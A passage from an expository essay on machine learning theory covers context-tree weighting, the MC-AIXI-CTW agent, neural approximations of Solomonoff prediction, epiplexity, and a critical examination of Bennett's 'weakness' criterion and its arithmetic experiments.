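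The learner could also average over the coins, weighting each by $2^{-L(H)}$, instead of selecting one. The average encodes the 100 tosses in 91.9 bits, slightly fewer than the 92.1 for the best single coin. Averaging always gives a shorter encoding when at least two models give the data nonzero probability, because the best model is only one term of the sum.

### Why a simple class helps

A model chosen because it encodes past data in a short message will not necessarily predict well. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, offers a justification for preferring simplicity that does not assume the truth is simple. The argument concerns classification, where the learner sorts examples into two categories and each example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

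A class of hypotheses is simple here if it cannot fit every possible labelling of a large set of examples. Given enough data, every hypothesis in such a class probably has an error rate on the data within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of its true error rate. A learner that picks the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the data then has a true error rate at most $2\varepsilon$ above the best in the class. If the best hypothesis is wrong 30% of the time and $\varepsilon$ is 2%, the learner is wrong at most 34% of the time.

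That guarantee would not help much if the class were poor, but Sterkenburg points out that the learner can probably tell when it is. Errors on the training data reflect the true errors, so a poor class will produce a high error rate in training. He extends the argument to a rule, similar to minimum description length, that balances fit against simplicity across increasingly large classes.

This seems a better reason for simplicity than the claim that Occam's razor is generally rational. But it supports keeping the *class* of hypotheses simple rather than preferring short hypotheses, since even a long hypothesis belongs to some simple class, such as the class containing only that hypothesis. The argument also assumes independent draws, so it does not directly cover sequences in which each bit depends on earlier ones, or agents whose actions change what they see next.

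### Averaging over context trees

None of the nine coins can predict 101010…, because a coin's odds don't depend on earlier bits. *Context-tree weighting*, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, uses models whose predictions depend on the last few bits. Each model is a *suffix tree*. The most recent bit determines the first branch to follow, the bit before it determines the second, and so on until a leaf, which has its own coin for predicting the next bit. One such tree uses coin A after a 1, coin B after a 0 that follows a 1, and coin C after two 0s.

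The method averages over all trees up to a fixed depth $D$. There are 2 such trees for $D = 1$, 5 for $D = 2$, 26 for $D = 3$, 677 for $D = 4$ and 458,330 for $D = 5$. Computing each tree's prediction separately soon becomes infeasible as $D$ grows, but the trees share most of their parts.

For each context, such as "the last two bits were 0", the method counts the zeros $a$ and ones $b$ that have followed it, and estimates the probability of another 1 as $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$. Let $P_{\text{kt}}^n$ be the probability that these estimates gave to all the bits seen so far in context $n$. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, give the weighted probability at each node as

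$$P_w^n := \begin{cases} P_{\text{kt}}^n & \text{if } n \text{ is at depth } D,\\ \tfrac12 P_{\text{kt}}^n + \tfrac12 P_w^{n0}\,P_w^{n1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first term in the second line stands for trees that stop at this node and use a single coin. The second term stands for trees that branch on the next bit further back, into the contexts $n0$ and $n1$. Expanding the recursion from the root gives a weighted average over all the trees, where a tree $M$ has weight $2^{-\Gamma_D(M)}$. Here $\Gamma_D(M)$ is the number of nodes in the tree, not counting leaves at the maximum depth. This is the tree's description length in bits, since each counted node needs one bit to encode whether the tree stops there.

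Take $D=1$ and the data 10101010, and suppose that the bit before them was a 0. The single-coin tree uses only the totals, four 1s and four 0s, and gives the data a probability of about 0.0011. The other tree counts the bits that follow a 0 separately from those that follow a 1. Every bit after a 0 is a 1, and every bit after a 1 is a 0, so each group has four identical bits and gets a probability of $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac56\cdot\tfrac78\approx0.273$. The probability of all the data is the product, about 0.0748. The trees started with equal weights, so the second one now has 98.6% of the total. It gives a probability of 0.9 that the next bit is a 1, and the weighted average of both trees is 0.894. The frequency counter that never learned this sequence would still give 0.5.

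Averaging takes little computation because a new bit changes the counts only in the contexts that match the bits before it. With a depth of 5 there are six of these, from "any past" to "these exact last five bits", so six updates are enough for all 458,330 trees. The method also creates nodes only for contexts that have occurred. After 1,000 bits, a tree of depth 24 has at most about 24,000 nodes, whereas the full tree would have more than 33 million.

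### How close it comes to the best tree

By dominance, the average's code is at most $\Gamma_D(M)$ bits longer than that of any single tree $M$. The tree also has to learn the biases of its coins. Compared with a tree that has $m$ leaves and already knows the best bias for each of them, the excess after $n\ge m$ bits is at most

$$\Gamma_D(M) + \frac{m}{2}\log_2\frac{n}{m} + m.$$

With four leaves and a million bits of data, that is at most 47 bits. The bound holds for every sequence.

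Since the bound compares the method only with other trees, it guarantees little for a sequence that no tree predicts well. For any depth $d$, one such sequence repeats $d+1$ zeros followed by a single 1. With $d=3$ it is 000010000100001…, where the next bit is 0 after three zeros and 1 after four. A tree that uses only the last three bits has the same input in both cases, so for two of every five bits it can do no better than give 0 and 1 a probability of one half each, however long the sequence runs.

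The best tree of depth 3 needs about 400,000 bits to encode the first million bits of this sequence, while context-tree weighting with $D=4$ needs at most about 56. But a tree of depth 4 has the same problem with a repeated pattern of five zeros followed by a 1, so increasing the depth doesn't solve it in general. The depth-3 tree still predicts three of every five bits in the original sequence, so a model that is wrong about the source can still be useful.

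### Adding a planner

Context-tree weighting can take the place of the universal prior in AIXI, which makes the agent's beliefs computable but not its planning. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation*, joined it to a search that samples possible futures instead of examining all of them. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, chooses an action in roughly this way:

1. Encode the past actions, observations and rewards as bits. Use the context tree to predict the observation and reward bits. The action bits serve only as context, since the agent chooses them itself.
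2. Simulate a future by trying an action, drawing an observation and a reward from the tree's predictions, and repeating this up to the planning horizon.
3. Do this many times. In each simulation, favour actions with a high average reward so far, but add a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried.
4. Take the action with the highest average, observe what really happens, and update the tree.

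As the number of simulations grows, the agent's choice approaches the best action under its model. Hutter's survey *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* reports that the same agent learned noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules. This was an important early demonstration that an agent built on AIXI's formula could run. But most of these games are tiny. Kuhn poker uses only three cards, and noughts and crosses has 5,478 legal positions.

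The class is also restrictive for an agent because each cycle uses up several bits of the tree's depth. If the action, observation and reward take one bit each, a tree of depth 24 covers eight cycles. If the agent picked up a key nine cycles ago, and nothing since has indicated whether it has the key, the tree cannot use the pickup to predict whether a door will open.

The bound on code length does not determine how much reward the agent will collect, either. Like Solomonoff's theorem, it does not rule out false beliefs about untried actions. The earlier result for ergodic environments does not quite solve this problem, because it applies to an agent that plans exactly, and MC-AIXI-CTW does so only in the limit of infinitely many simulations.

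### Networks trained on random programs

Neural networks are a much richer class of models than context trees. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to train networks to approximate Solomonoff prediction. Their method relies on the fact that a network with the lowest possible average loss on a mixture of sources makes the same predictions as a Bayesian who knows the mixture but not which source is producing the data. If random programs generate the training data, the mixture is a version of the universal prior.

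To keep the data finite, they limit programs to $L$ bits, running time to $s$ steps and output to $n$ symbols. For outputs up to that length, this gives a computable prior:

$$M_{s,L,n}(x) := \sum_{\substack{p\,:\,\ell(p)\le L,\\ U^s(p)=x*}} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

$U^s(p)$ is what the universal machine has printed after running $p$ for $s$ steps. As all three limits grow, $M_{s,L,n}$ approaches the universal prior. With fixed limits, it leaves out some programs. In the three-program example from the first section, a limit of $L=5$ would exclude the 6-bit program C, so the learner would have no hypothesis left if C turned out to be right.

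In the experiments, the programs came from a small language with seven instructions. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols. The researchers trained five types of network, each in three sizes, on about 16 billion symbols per network. They also trained networks on sequences from random context trees and on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

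The clearest result comes from the context trees, where the networks can be compared with the best possible predictions, those of context-tree weighting. Across 6,000 test sequences, the largest Transformer (the type of network behind most language models) matched these predictions, and the largest LSTM, an older type with a running memory, came close. So ordinary training can produce a network that behaves like an average over a huge number of models, without anyone programming it to.

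No one can compute the ideal predictions for random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with an upper bound on the ideal loss. They calculated this bound from the program that had produced each sequence, after removing its useless instructions. All the networks beat the bound without seeing the program. But the bound is loose, since many other programs may print the same sequence, so beating it does not show how close the networks are to the ideal. When the researchers moved these networks to the algorithmic tasks, the Transformers became slightly more accurate.

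The networks did worse on longer sequences. Transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols did not perform as well on sequences of 1,024, while LSTMs did best on the context-tree data. Performance on longer sequences matters because Solomonoff's theorem covers an infinite sequence of predictions. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they "cannot guarantee" that their networks mimic the universality of Solomonoff's method.

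Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that a network can fit its training data, even data generated by random programs, and still do anything on inputs it has not seen. The synthetic data therefore cannot fully explain good results on new inputs. The architecture and training method must already favour some continuations over others, but whether they favour short programs in general is an open question.

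The same paper describes two follow-ups from 2026. Cowsik and colleagues let the generator of random programs evolve together with the network that learns from it. Shaw and colleagues train a network to approximate minimum description length, so that the training objective also includes the number of bits needed to describe the model.

### What a nearly optimal predictor can get wrong

No real network reaches the lowest possible loss. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how much of Solomonoff's guarantee still holds if a predictor's average loss over a whole sequence is within $\eta$ bits of the minimum. The answer for the average source differs from the answer for a particular one.

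Averaged over sources drawn from the prior, the approximation adds at most $0.69\,\eta$ to the expected squared error, summed over all time steps and both possible next bits. With $\eta=0.01$, that is less than 0.007.

For a single source $\mu$ with prior weight $w_\mu$, the guarantee becomes

$$\text{total squared error} \;\le\; 1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu}+\frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right).$$

If the weight is $2^{-20}$, the exact mixture has a total error of at most 14, while the bound for the approximate predictor is about 11,500.

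A simple construction shows why the second number has to be so large. Suppose the opening bits of a sequence have probability $2^{-20}$ under the mixture, and the predictor is changed so that after this opening it gives each next bit probability one half for 10,485 steps, as long as the sequence continues as before. Each changed prediction adds at most one bit of loss, and the opening occurs only about once in a million cases, so the average loss rises by less than 0.01 bits. On the sequence itself, however, these changes add over 5,200 to the predictor's error.

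Li and Teng prove that for a universal prior, this kind of penalty is unavoidable for infinitely many sources $\mu$ and grows in proportion to $\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$, whereas Solomonoff's own bound grows only in proportion to $K(\mu)$. An approximation that looks almost perfect on average may therefore be useless for a complex source. The construction picks the worst predictor that meets the condition, so the result does not show that trained networks fail in this way.

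The choice of universal machine also matters more for an approximate predictor. For the exact predictor, a change of machine that alters program lengths by up to $c$ bits adds an error of order $c$. If an approximate predictor is trained with one machine's prior and tested under another's, the average error may grow by order $c+4^c\eta$, where $4^c$ is about a million for $c=10$.

The theory suggests giving rare but important families of tasks a larger share of the training data. If such a family makes up a fraction $\lambda$ of the data, its penalty averages at most about $\eta/\lambda$, however rare the family was before. Giving it a tenth of the data would lower this bound from $\eta$ times a million to $\eta$ times ten. But someone has to know in advance which tasks will matter. Li and Teng drafted the proofs with AI tools and then checked them, and most are very recent. The proofs also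 cover only prediction. They do not show that an agent with a lower average loss will choose better actions, and its predictions may fail in a rare situation where the stakes are highest.

### Structure within a time limit

Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use a two-part code to measure data instead of ranking hypotheses. They allow only models that run within a time limit $T$, and find the one that gives the shortest total description on average. The length of that model is the *epiplexity* of the data, and the remaining bits are the data's *time-bounded entropy*:

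$$P^* := \arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}\big\{|P| + \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 P(X)]\big\}, \qquad \text{epiplexity} := |P^*|.$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_T$ is the set of models that meet the time limit, $|P|$ is a model's length in bits, and $X$ is the data. Epiplexity is meant to separate structure that a learner can extract from noise that it can only record. Fair coin tosses have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short model predicts them as well as any model can. A string of zeros has almost no entropy or epiplexity.

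Suppose that three models are available for 10,000 bits of data:

| Model | Length | Time needed | Bits left for the data | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50 | a second | 9,000 | 9,050 |
| B | 300 | an hour | 2,000 | 2,300 |
| C | 120 | a million years | 0 | 120 |

With a time limit of one minute, the best model is A and the epiplexity is 50 bits. With a limit of one day, it rises to 300 bits because the learner can use B and extract more structure. With unlimited time, it falls to 120 bits because C explains everything with a shorter program. Epiplexity therefore depends on the learner as well as the data. The output of the fast pseudorandom generator from the previous section looks like coin tosses to a learner that cannot find the hidden key in time, so the output's epiplexity for that learner is close to zero.

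Finzi and colleagues report that their estimates of epiplexity track how well networks perform on other tasks after training on the data, so epiplexity could help in choosing training data. But it is not a proxy in the sense of the first section, because it can't be used to judge which of two hypotheses that fit the same data is more likely to be right. High epiplexity also does not ensure that the structure in the data is useful. A catalogue of rules for a card game may contain plenty of learnable structure but not help an agent that never plays the game. No theorem appears to link higher epiplexity to better action.

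### Do language models approximate universal prediction?

Large language models learn from far more varied data than context trees or short random programs, and there are several reasons to think they move towards universal prediction. Their ability correlates with how well they compress data, as described in the first section. They can also pick up a new pattern from a few examples in their input, which several theoretical papers argue resembles Bayesian inference. Ebtekar and colleagues cite findings that wide networks tend towards functions that much narrower networks can compute, which is at least related to a preference for short programs.

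Compression rates usually leave out the bits needed to describe the model, so they need some care as evidence for minimum description length. A network with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 1.12 trillion bits. If it compresses a gigabyte of text from 8 billion bits to 1 billion, a two-part message containing the parameters and the compressed text is about 140 times longer than the original. A fairer method is for the sender to transmit the short program that trains the network, then encode each piece of text using the network's current predictions before training on it. The receiver repeats the same training, so the parameters never have to be sent. The total length is the length of the training program plus the sum of the losses during training, so with enough data a large network can be part of a short description.

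Genewein and colleagues suggest that training language models can be viewed as approximating universal compression with limited resources, and that the approximation improves with scale. Following AIXI's formula would then mean adding explicit planning to such a predictor. They take this as some support for the idea that current methods could go quite far, but call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive" and note that today's models still have difficulty with continual learning, very long inputs and robust planning.

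Ebtekar and colleagues make the strongest theoretical case for universal prediction as an ideal. They give Solomonoff's predictor access to all the background information that an observer has, such as a snapshot of the internet. They prove that another predictor's total loss, in bits, can be lower by at most the amount of additional information its code contains about the data, plus a constant. For example, a predictor whose code contains 500 bits of inside information about tomorrow's football results may do better by about 500 bits, but no short program could have produced that information from the background. Including the background also makes the choice of machine less arbitrary, because it covers any programming language the observer knows.

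But the predictor in this theorem is incomputable, and the bound does not carry over to a trained network. Every language model is a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any such predictor may fall infinitely far behind another that takes about as long to run. The evidence so far makes it plausible that networks learn broad mixtures of models and that larger networks do this better, but it cannot bound how badly a given network will do on a source that was rare in its training.

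## Weakness: ranking hypotheses by how much they leave open

Speed priors and restricted model classes change how a learner measures length, but they still favour short descriptions. In 2022 Bennett proposed counting how much a hypothesis leaves open, regardless of its length. He calls this count *weakness*, and his learner picks the weakest hypothesis that fits the data. He names the underlying principle "Bennett's Razor": explanations "should be no more specific than necessary".

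Bennett also claims to have proved that no other proxy is better on average. That claim depends on exactly what the weakness measure counts, so the definitions matter more than they usually do for a rule of thumb.

### Copying two bits

A small example from Bennett's 2022 preprint illustrates the idea. Each string has four bits, where the first two are the input and the last two are the output. The learner has seen two correct strings, 1111 and 0101. Here are two rules that fit them:

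- The third bit copies the first, and the second and fourth bits are both 1.
- The third bit copies the first, and the fourth bit copies the second.

The first rule allows only the two strings the learner has already seen. The second also allows 1010 and 0000, so it is weaker. If the next input is 10, the first rule has no answer, while the second gives 1010.

Weakness does not always single out one rule. A second rule, that the third bit copies the first and the fourth bit is always 1, also fits the examples. It allows four strings (1111, 0101, 1011 and 0001), so it ties with the copying rule. But for the input 10, the second rule gives 1011. The learner would need another example to decide between them.

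Length has a different problem, because the same rule can have several lengths. Bennett's language for this example has separate facts for "the first bit equals the third" and "the second bit equals the fourth", and a single fact that means both. The copying rule therefore has length 2 when written with the separate facts and length 1 when written with the single fact, but it allows the same four strings either way.

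Bennett (2024) goes further in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, arguing that every constraint, weak or strong, can have an equally simple form. Simple rules do often generalise well in practice, which he explains by the limited number of short forms in a finite language, since these may go to weak constraints. In English, for example, "dog" is both shorter and less specific than "wire-haired dachshund". On this view, short hypotheses generalise well because they tend to be weak, and their length has no effect of its own.

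Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, suggests how this correlation could arise. A bounded system can hold only a finite amount of information, and processes such as natural selection favour systems that predict accurately, so simple forms come to express weak constraints. He calls choosing simple hypotheses "simp-maxing" and choosing weak ones "w-maxing", and notes that a system can do both.

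### States, facts and statements

Bennett's formal definitions start from the world instead of from programs, because he wants to avoid an interpreter between the agent and its environment. His terms have changed over the years. The ones below follow *Why is anything conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024), except that "fact" replaces "program", which elsewhere means something that a machine runs.

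A *state* is one way the world could be, and $\Phi$ is the set of all states. A *fact* is the set of states in which it is true. In the four-bit example there are 16 states, one for each string, and the fact "the first bit is 1" is the set of the eight strings that start with 1.

A *vocabulary* $v$ is a finite set of facts. It represents everything that a particular body or machine can register or do, including its sensors, memory and actuators. A *statement* is a set of facts from the vocabulary that can all be true together, so the set of all statements is

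$$L_v := \{\,l \subseteq v : \text{some state makes every fact in } l \text{ true}\,\}.$$

"The first bit is 1" and "the first bit equals the third" together form a statement because both are true of 1010, but "the first bit is 1" and "the first bit is 0" do not, because they can't both be true. A longer statement gives more information about the world, since each added fact can only rule out states.

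The *extension* of a statement $x$ is the set of all statements that contain it:

$$E_x := \{\,y \in L_v : x \subseteq y\,\}.$$

These are all the ways of completing $x$ by adding zero or more facts. For a set $X$ of statements, $E_X$ contains every statement that completes at least one member of $X$.

### Tasks, policies and weakness

A *task* consists of a set $I$ of inputs and a set $O$ of correct outputs. The inputs are statements, and each output is a completion of some input, so it contains the input plus whatever the agent adds. In Bennett's chess example, an input is a board position, and a correct output is a sequence of moves that starts from that position and ends with the agent winning.

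A *policy* $\pi$ is a statement that limits which outputs may complete an input. It is correct for the task if

$$E_I \cap E_\pi = O.$$

A policy $\pi$ is correct if, among all possible completions of the inputs, those that contain $\pi$ are exactly the correct outputs. To use $\pi$ on an input $i$, the agent chooses any statement that contains both $i$ and $\pi$.

A task usually has several correct policies. The *weakness* of a policy is the size of its extension:

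$$w(\pi) := |E_\pi|.$$

This count covers completions of every possible input. All correct policies allow exactly the same outputs for the known inputs, so a proxy can only rank them by the outputs they allow for other inputs.

The examples the learner has seen so far form a *child task*. Its *parent* is a larger task that has all the child's inputs, at least one more input, and all the child's correct outputs. A policy that is correct for the child generalises if it is also correct for the parent. A single wrong output on the parent task is enough for it to fail.

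This setting is much simpler than AIXI's, since the agent makes a single choice, which is either correct or not. Bennett argues that little is lost, because one output can encode a whole plan and a threshold can define which outcomes are "good enough". But a policy that barely meets the threshold then counts as much as one that far exceeds it. A proof about correct policies therefore applies to total reward only if one first specifies how correctness translates into reward.

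### An example with eleven states

The following example is not one of Bennett's. It shows that the weakest policy and the shortest one can differ when the language contains every statement that his definition allows. The world has eleven states, and the vocabulary has 14 facts. These sets list all the facts that are true in each state:

- {c, s, t, u}
- {c, s, p1}, {c, s, p2}, {c, s, p3} and {c, s, p4}
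- {c, t, u, q1, q2, q3}
- {c, r}
- {c, t, a}
- {c, u, b}
- {q1}
- {q2}

Every subset of these sets is also a statement. The last two states add no new statements, but without them q1, q2 and q3 would be true in exactly the same state and would count as one fact.

The inputs are {s, t, u}, {r}, {a} and {b}, and the only correct output is {c, s, t, u}. So the right response to {s, t, u} is to add c. The other three inputs have no correct output, which the definition of a task permits, and they rule out policies that are too loose. The policy {c} fails because it allows {c, r} as a completion of {r}. Similarly, {c, t} fails because of {a}, and {c, u} because of {b}. A policy without c, such as {s}, fails because it allows the agent to leave {s, t, u} unchanged.

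Five correct policies remain:

| Policy | Length | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {c, s} | 2 | 8 |
| {c, t, u} | 3 | 9 |
| {c, s, t} | 3 | 2 |
| {c, s, u} | 3 | 2 |
| {c, s, t, u} | 4 | 1 |

The extension of {c, s} contains eight statements: {c, s} itself, {c, s, t}, {c, s, u}, {c, s, t, u}, and one for each of p1 to p4. The extension of {c, t, u} contains nine: {c, s, t, u}, and {c, t, u} combined with each of the eight subsets of {q1, q2, q3}. Weakness therefore selects {c, t, u}, which has the larger extension, while description length selects {c, s}, which is shorter.

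Removing a fact from a policy never shrinks its extension, so length and weakness cannot rank two policies in opposite orders if one contains the other. They can do so here because {c, s} and {c, t, u} constrain different things. The facts p1 to p4 exclude one another, so each adds only one completion to {c, s}. The facts q1 to q3 can be true together, so their combinations give {c, t, u} many more completions.

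{c, t, u} is the weaker policy even though it is true in only two of the eleven states and {c, s} is true in five. Weakness counts statements, not states, and a single state in which many facts are true can contribute many statements. This differs from ordinary logic, where a claim that is true in more situations is usually less specific.

Either policy may generalise, depending on the parent task. If the parent task adds the input {p1}, with {c, s, p1} as its correct output, then {c, s} generalises and {c, t, u} fails because it allows no output for that input. If the parent instead adds the input {q3}, and its correct outputs are the four statements that contain c, t, u and q3, then {c, t, u} generalises and {c, s} fails. Bennett argues for the weaker policy by comparing how many possible parent tasks favour each choice.

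### The counterexample in the 2023 paper

Bennett's 2023 paper uses a different example to show that the shortest policy need not be the weakest. The vocabulary has eleven facts, and the paper lists six statements as the whole language. The inputs are {a, b} and {e, b}, the correct outputs are {a, b, c, d, j, k, z} and {e, b, g, d, j, k, z}, and the two correct policies are {z} and {j, k}. Although {z} is shorter, {j, k} is weaker because four of the six statements contain both j and k, while only two contain z.

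But the paper's own definition admits many more statements than these six. If a set of facts can be true together, so can any part of it, so every subset of each of the six is also a statement. The example's inputs and policies are among these smaller statements, but its count of extensions leaves them out. Counting them all gives {z} a weakness of 112 and {j, k} a weakness of 77, so {z} is both shorter and weaker.

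The task also has no correct policy. A correct policy would have to make the agent add c when the input is {a, b}, since otherwise the agent could stop at a smaller statement that is not a correct output. But the other correct output does not contain c, so a policy containing c would rule it out.

The 2022 preprint used the same example but also required every statement in a policy's extension to use only facts that appear in some correct output. One completion of {j, k} contains f and h, which appear in neither correct output, so {j, k} would not have been a correct policy. The 2023 paper drops this requirement. These mistakes do not affect the conclusion that length and weakness can disagree, which the eleven-state example establishes under the full definition.

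### Computable, but often slow to compute

Weakness is computable because the vocabulary is finite. A vocabulary of $|v|$ facts has $2^{|v|}$ subsets, so a program can list them, keep as statements those that some state makes true, and check which are correct policies. It can then count how many statements contain each correct policy and choose the policy with the highest count. Every step ends because no hypothesis is a program that might run forever.

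This assumes that the program can tell which facts can be true together. Nobody can list all the states of the real world, but for a particular problem one can often build the statements from the data. For regression, in which the learner predicts one number from another, Bennett suggests building the statements from the finite sets of numbers that the computer can represent as inputs and outputs.

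The computation required can still grow exponentially with the size of the vocabulary. In the eleven-state example, the 14 facts have 16,384 subsets, of which only 98 are statements. With 30 facts there may be about a billion statements. With 100 there may be about $10^{30}$, and listing them at a billion per second would take some 40 trillion years. A clever search can skip most of them, but not in the worst case, so Bennett concludes that the vocabulary has to be small.

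A vocabulary can also be too small to express the rule behind the data. Bennett measures how much there is to gain from choosing a weak policy by

$$\max_{\pi}\,\big(w(\pi) - |O|\big),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over the correct policies. In the eleven-state example this is $9 - 1 = 8$. If it is 0, no correct policy allows anything beyond the outputs that the learner already knows. That can happen because the learner already has a complete list of correct outputs, or because its vocabulary cannot express any rule that goes beyond them.

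A designer must therefore find a vocabulary that is small enough to search but still contains the facts that matter. Choosing a class of models for minimum description length poses much the same problem. Context-tree weighting has a fast algorithm for its class, but Bennett has no comparable method for finding the weakest policy.

### The arithmetic experiments

Bennett tested weakness against description length on binary addition and multiplication. Both the 2022 preprint and the 2023 paper report these experiments. Each problem had 16 correct strings of eight bits, with four bits of input followed by four of output. If the input represents two numbers from 0 to 3, the sum 3 + 2 = 5 becomes 11100101. A trial worked as follows:

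1. Choose one of the eight positions, and delete the bit there from all 16 strings. The results are the inputs, and the task is to restore the missing bit.
2. Draw a sample of the correct strings as examples. The sample size ranged from 4 to 14.
3. Find the weakest policy and the shortest policy that are correct for those examples.
4. Use each policy to complete all 16 inputs, and compare the results with the full set of correct strings.

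Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each sample size and measured how often a policy produced exactly the 16 correct strings, as well as the average share of those strings it produced. The table gives the first measure with its 95% confidence interval.

| Problem | Examples | Weakest, exactly right | Shortest, exactly right | Weakest, average share | Shortest, average share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
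| Addition | 6 | 0.11 ± 0.039 | 0.10 ± 0.037 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Addition | 10 | 0.27 ± 0.064 | 0.13 ± 0.048 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Addition | 14 | 0.68 ± 0.106 | 0.24 ± 0.097 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Multiplication | 6 | 0.05 ± 0.026 | 0.01 ± 0.011 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Multiplication | 10 | 0.16 ± 0.045 | 0.08 ± 0.034 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Multiplication | 14 | 0.46 ± 0.061 | 0.21 ± 0.050 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The weakest policy did at least as well as the shortest in every row. The difference was clearest for addition with 14 examples, where the weakest policy was exactly right in 68% of trials and the shortest in 24%. With six examples, the two were exactly right about equally often.

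Bennett reports that weakness generalised at between 1.1 and 5 times the rate of description length. The factor of 5 comes from multiplication with six examples, where both policies nearly always failed. The intervals in that row match 256 trials, which would mean about 12 successes for the weakest policy and 2 for the shortest. The advantage is probably real, but two successes are far too few to measure its size. In the rows with 10 or 14 examples, the weakest policy was exactly right 2 to 2.8 times as often as the shortest, which is a better summary.

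Two of Bennett's later papers, *Is Complexity an Illusion?* and his 2025 survey, misstate this range as a 110–500% *improvement*. A rate 1.1 to 5 times as high is an improvement of 10–400%. Bennett's doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025), correctly gives the figure as 110–500% of the other rate.

The average share is weaker evidence than the rate of exact success because it does not penalise wrong strings. A policy that accepted both values of the missing bit for every input would produce all 16 correct strings and get a perfect share without predicting anything. Weaker policies tend to accept more strings, so this score is biased towards them.

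### What the experiments compared

The losing method in these experiments minimised the length of a logical formula, which Bennett describes as the closest analogue to $K$. He says his framework cannot accommodate $K$ itself, because a program's length depends on a machine that interprets it. The experiments did not include a speed prior or a method such as context-tree weighting, so they do not show how weakness compares with other computable measures in general.

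The baseline is a reasonable version of minimum description length. All correct policies allow the same outputs for the known inputs, so a natural code would use the same number of bits for the data under any of them, and only the length of the policy would matter.

But formula length depends heavily on which logical operations are available. Bennett's formulae used "not", "and" and "or", which make formulae for addition long. The last bit of a sum is 1 when exactly one of the two numbers being added ends in 1, and in his language that takes a formula such as "(x and not y) or (y and not x)". A language with a single symbol for "exactly one of" would make it much shorter. The shortest policy might do better in such a language, but the experiments did not vary the language.

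The set of policies the program could choose from must also have mattered for weakness. If any formula about the eight bits had been allowed, the weakest correct one would have rejected the known wrong strings and accepted everything else, including both values of the missing bit for every new input. It would hardly ever have been exactly right, so the success rates in the table are only possible with a narrower set of candidates. Weakness can lead to useful predictions only if the language excludes policies that leave every new input undecided.

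These tasks also do not fit the assumption in Bennett's proof that every task is equally likely, because addition and multiplication have far more structure than most tasks definable on eight bits. The experiments therefore cannot confirm the theorem, but they provide some separate evidence that weakness can help with structured problems. That evidence may be more useful in practice, since few people need to solve randomly chosen tasks.

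### A later benchmark

*Why is anything conscious?* argues that natural selection favours organisms that learn weak policies, and it treats consciousness as a consequence of such learning. A March 2026 version summarises a newer test, in which Bennett and colleagues generated random vocabularies and compared the weakest policy with the shortest under what they call a "natural ignorance prior". They measured *regret*, or how far each choice fell short of the best possible one.

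The weakest policy had zero regret. In one benchmark, the shortest policy had a regret of about 13.4 bits, meaning its odds were worse by a factor of $2^{13.4}$, or about 10,800. The gap was far smaller in the arithmetic experiments, where the weakest policy was at most about five times as likely to succeed.

If the ignorance prior gives every task the same probability, as Bennett's theorem assumes, the theorem predicts a regret of exactly zero. The benchmark then mainly checks that the theory is consistent with its own assumptions, and shows how much worse ranking by length can do when those assumptions are true. It does not show that real tasks follow such a prior. The arithmetic experiments have less dramatic results but are more informative about real tasks, because Bennett chose the tasks independently of the prior.

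All of these results come from Bennett and his co-authors. A replication by another group, with several logical languages and a wider range of problems, would be a much stronger test.

### The Apperception Engine

Bennett also uses weakness to explain the success of the *Apperception Engine*, which Richard Evans and colleagues developed at DeepMind. The engine looks for logical rules that explain a sequence of observations. It has a strong built-in bias, partly inspired by Kant's philosophy, and considers only universally quantified rules, which apply to all objects of a kind. Bennett suggests that the engine generalises well because its designers gave it a suitable vocabulary and because universal rules are weak.

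The second part of this explanation is doubtful. Bennett's example of a simple statement that is not weak is "all things are blue crabs", which is a universal rule but an extremely specific claim. The explanation may instead mean that one general rule is weaker than a long list of rules for particular cases, because the list may allow nothing beyond those cases. That is plausible, but it is a conjecture until someone measures the weakness of the rules the engine finds and compares it with that of the alternatives.

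The 2022 preprint cites the Apperception Engine among the systems that judge hypotheses by their description length. If it does, its success is at least as much evidence for choosing short rules as for choosing weak ones. An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing only the engine's selection criterion, so that it picked the weakest set of rules instead of the shortest, and checking whether its predictions improved.

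### Weakness in neural networks

Bennett's ideas about neural networks are also conjectures. He argues that because a network runs on a finite digital machine, one could in principle describe its behaviour with a finite vocabulary that depends on the network's architecture. Ordinary training reduces the network's error on the data but is not designed to maximise weakness. He suggests this may be why language models fabricate things and contradict themselves. Bennett and colleagues add that a model may be inconsistent about an object because it represents that object as several objects.

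Bennett also wonders whether training for weakness could cause *grokking*, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. He accepts that a large enough network with enough data can learn any task, but thinks a learner that also maximised weakness would need fewer examples.

The preprint sketches how this might work with two networks. One is a classifier that takes an input and a proposed output and gives a score near 1 if the output is correct and near 0 if it is not. It serves as a policy, and training would push it to be as weak as possible while still fitting the examples. The other network learns to produce outputs that the classifier accepts.

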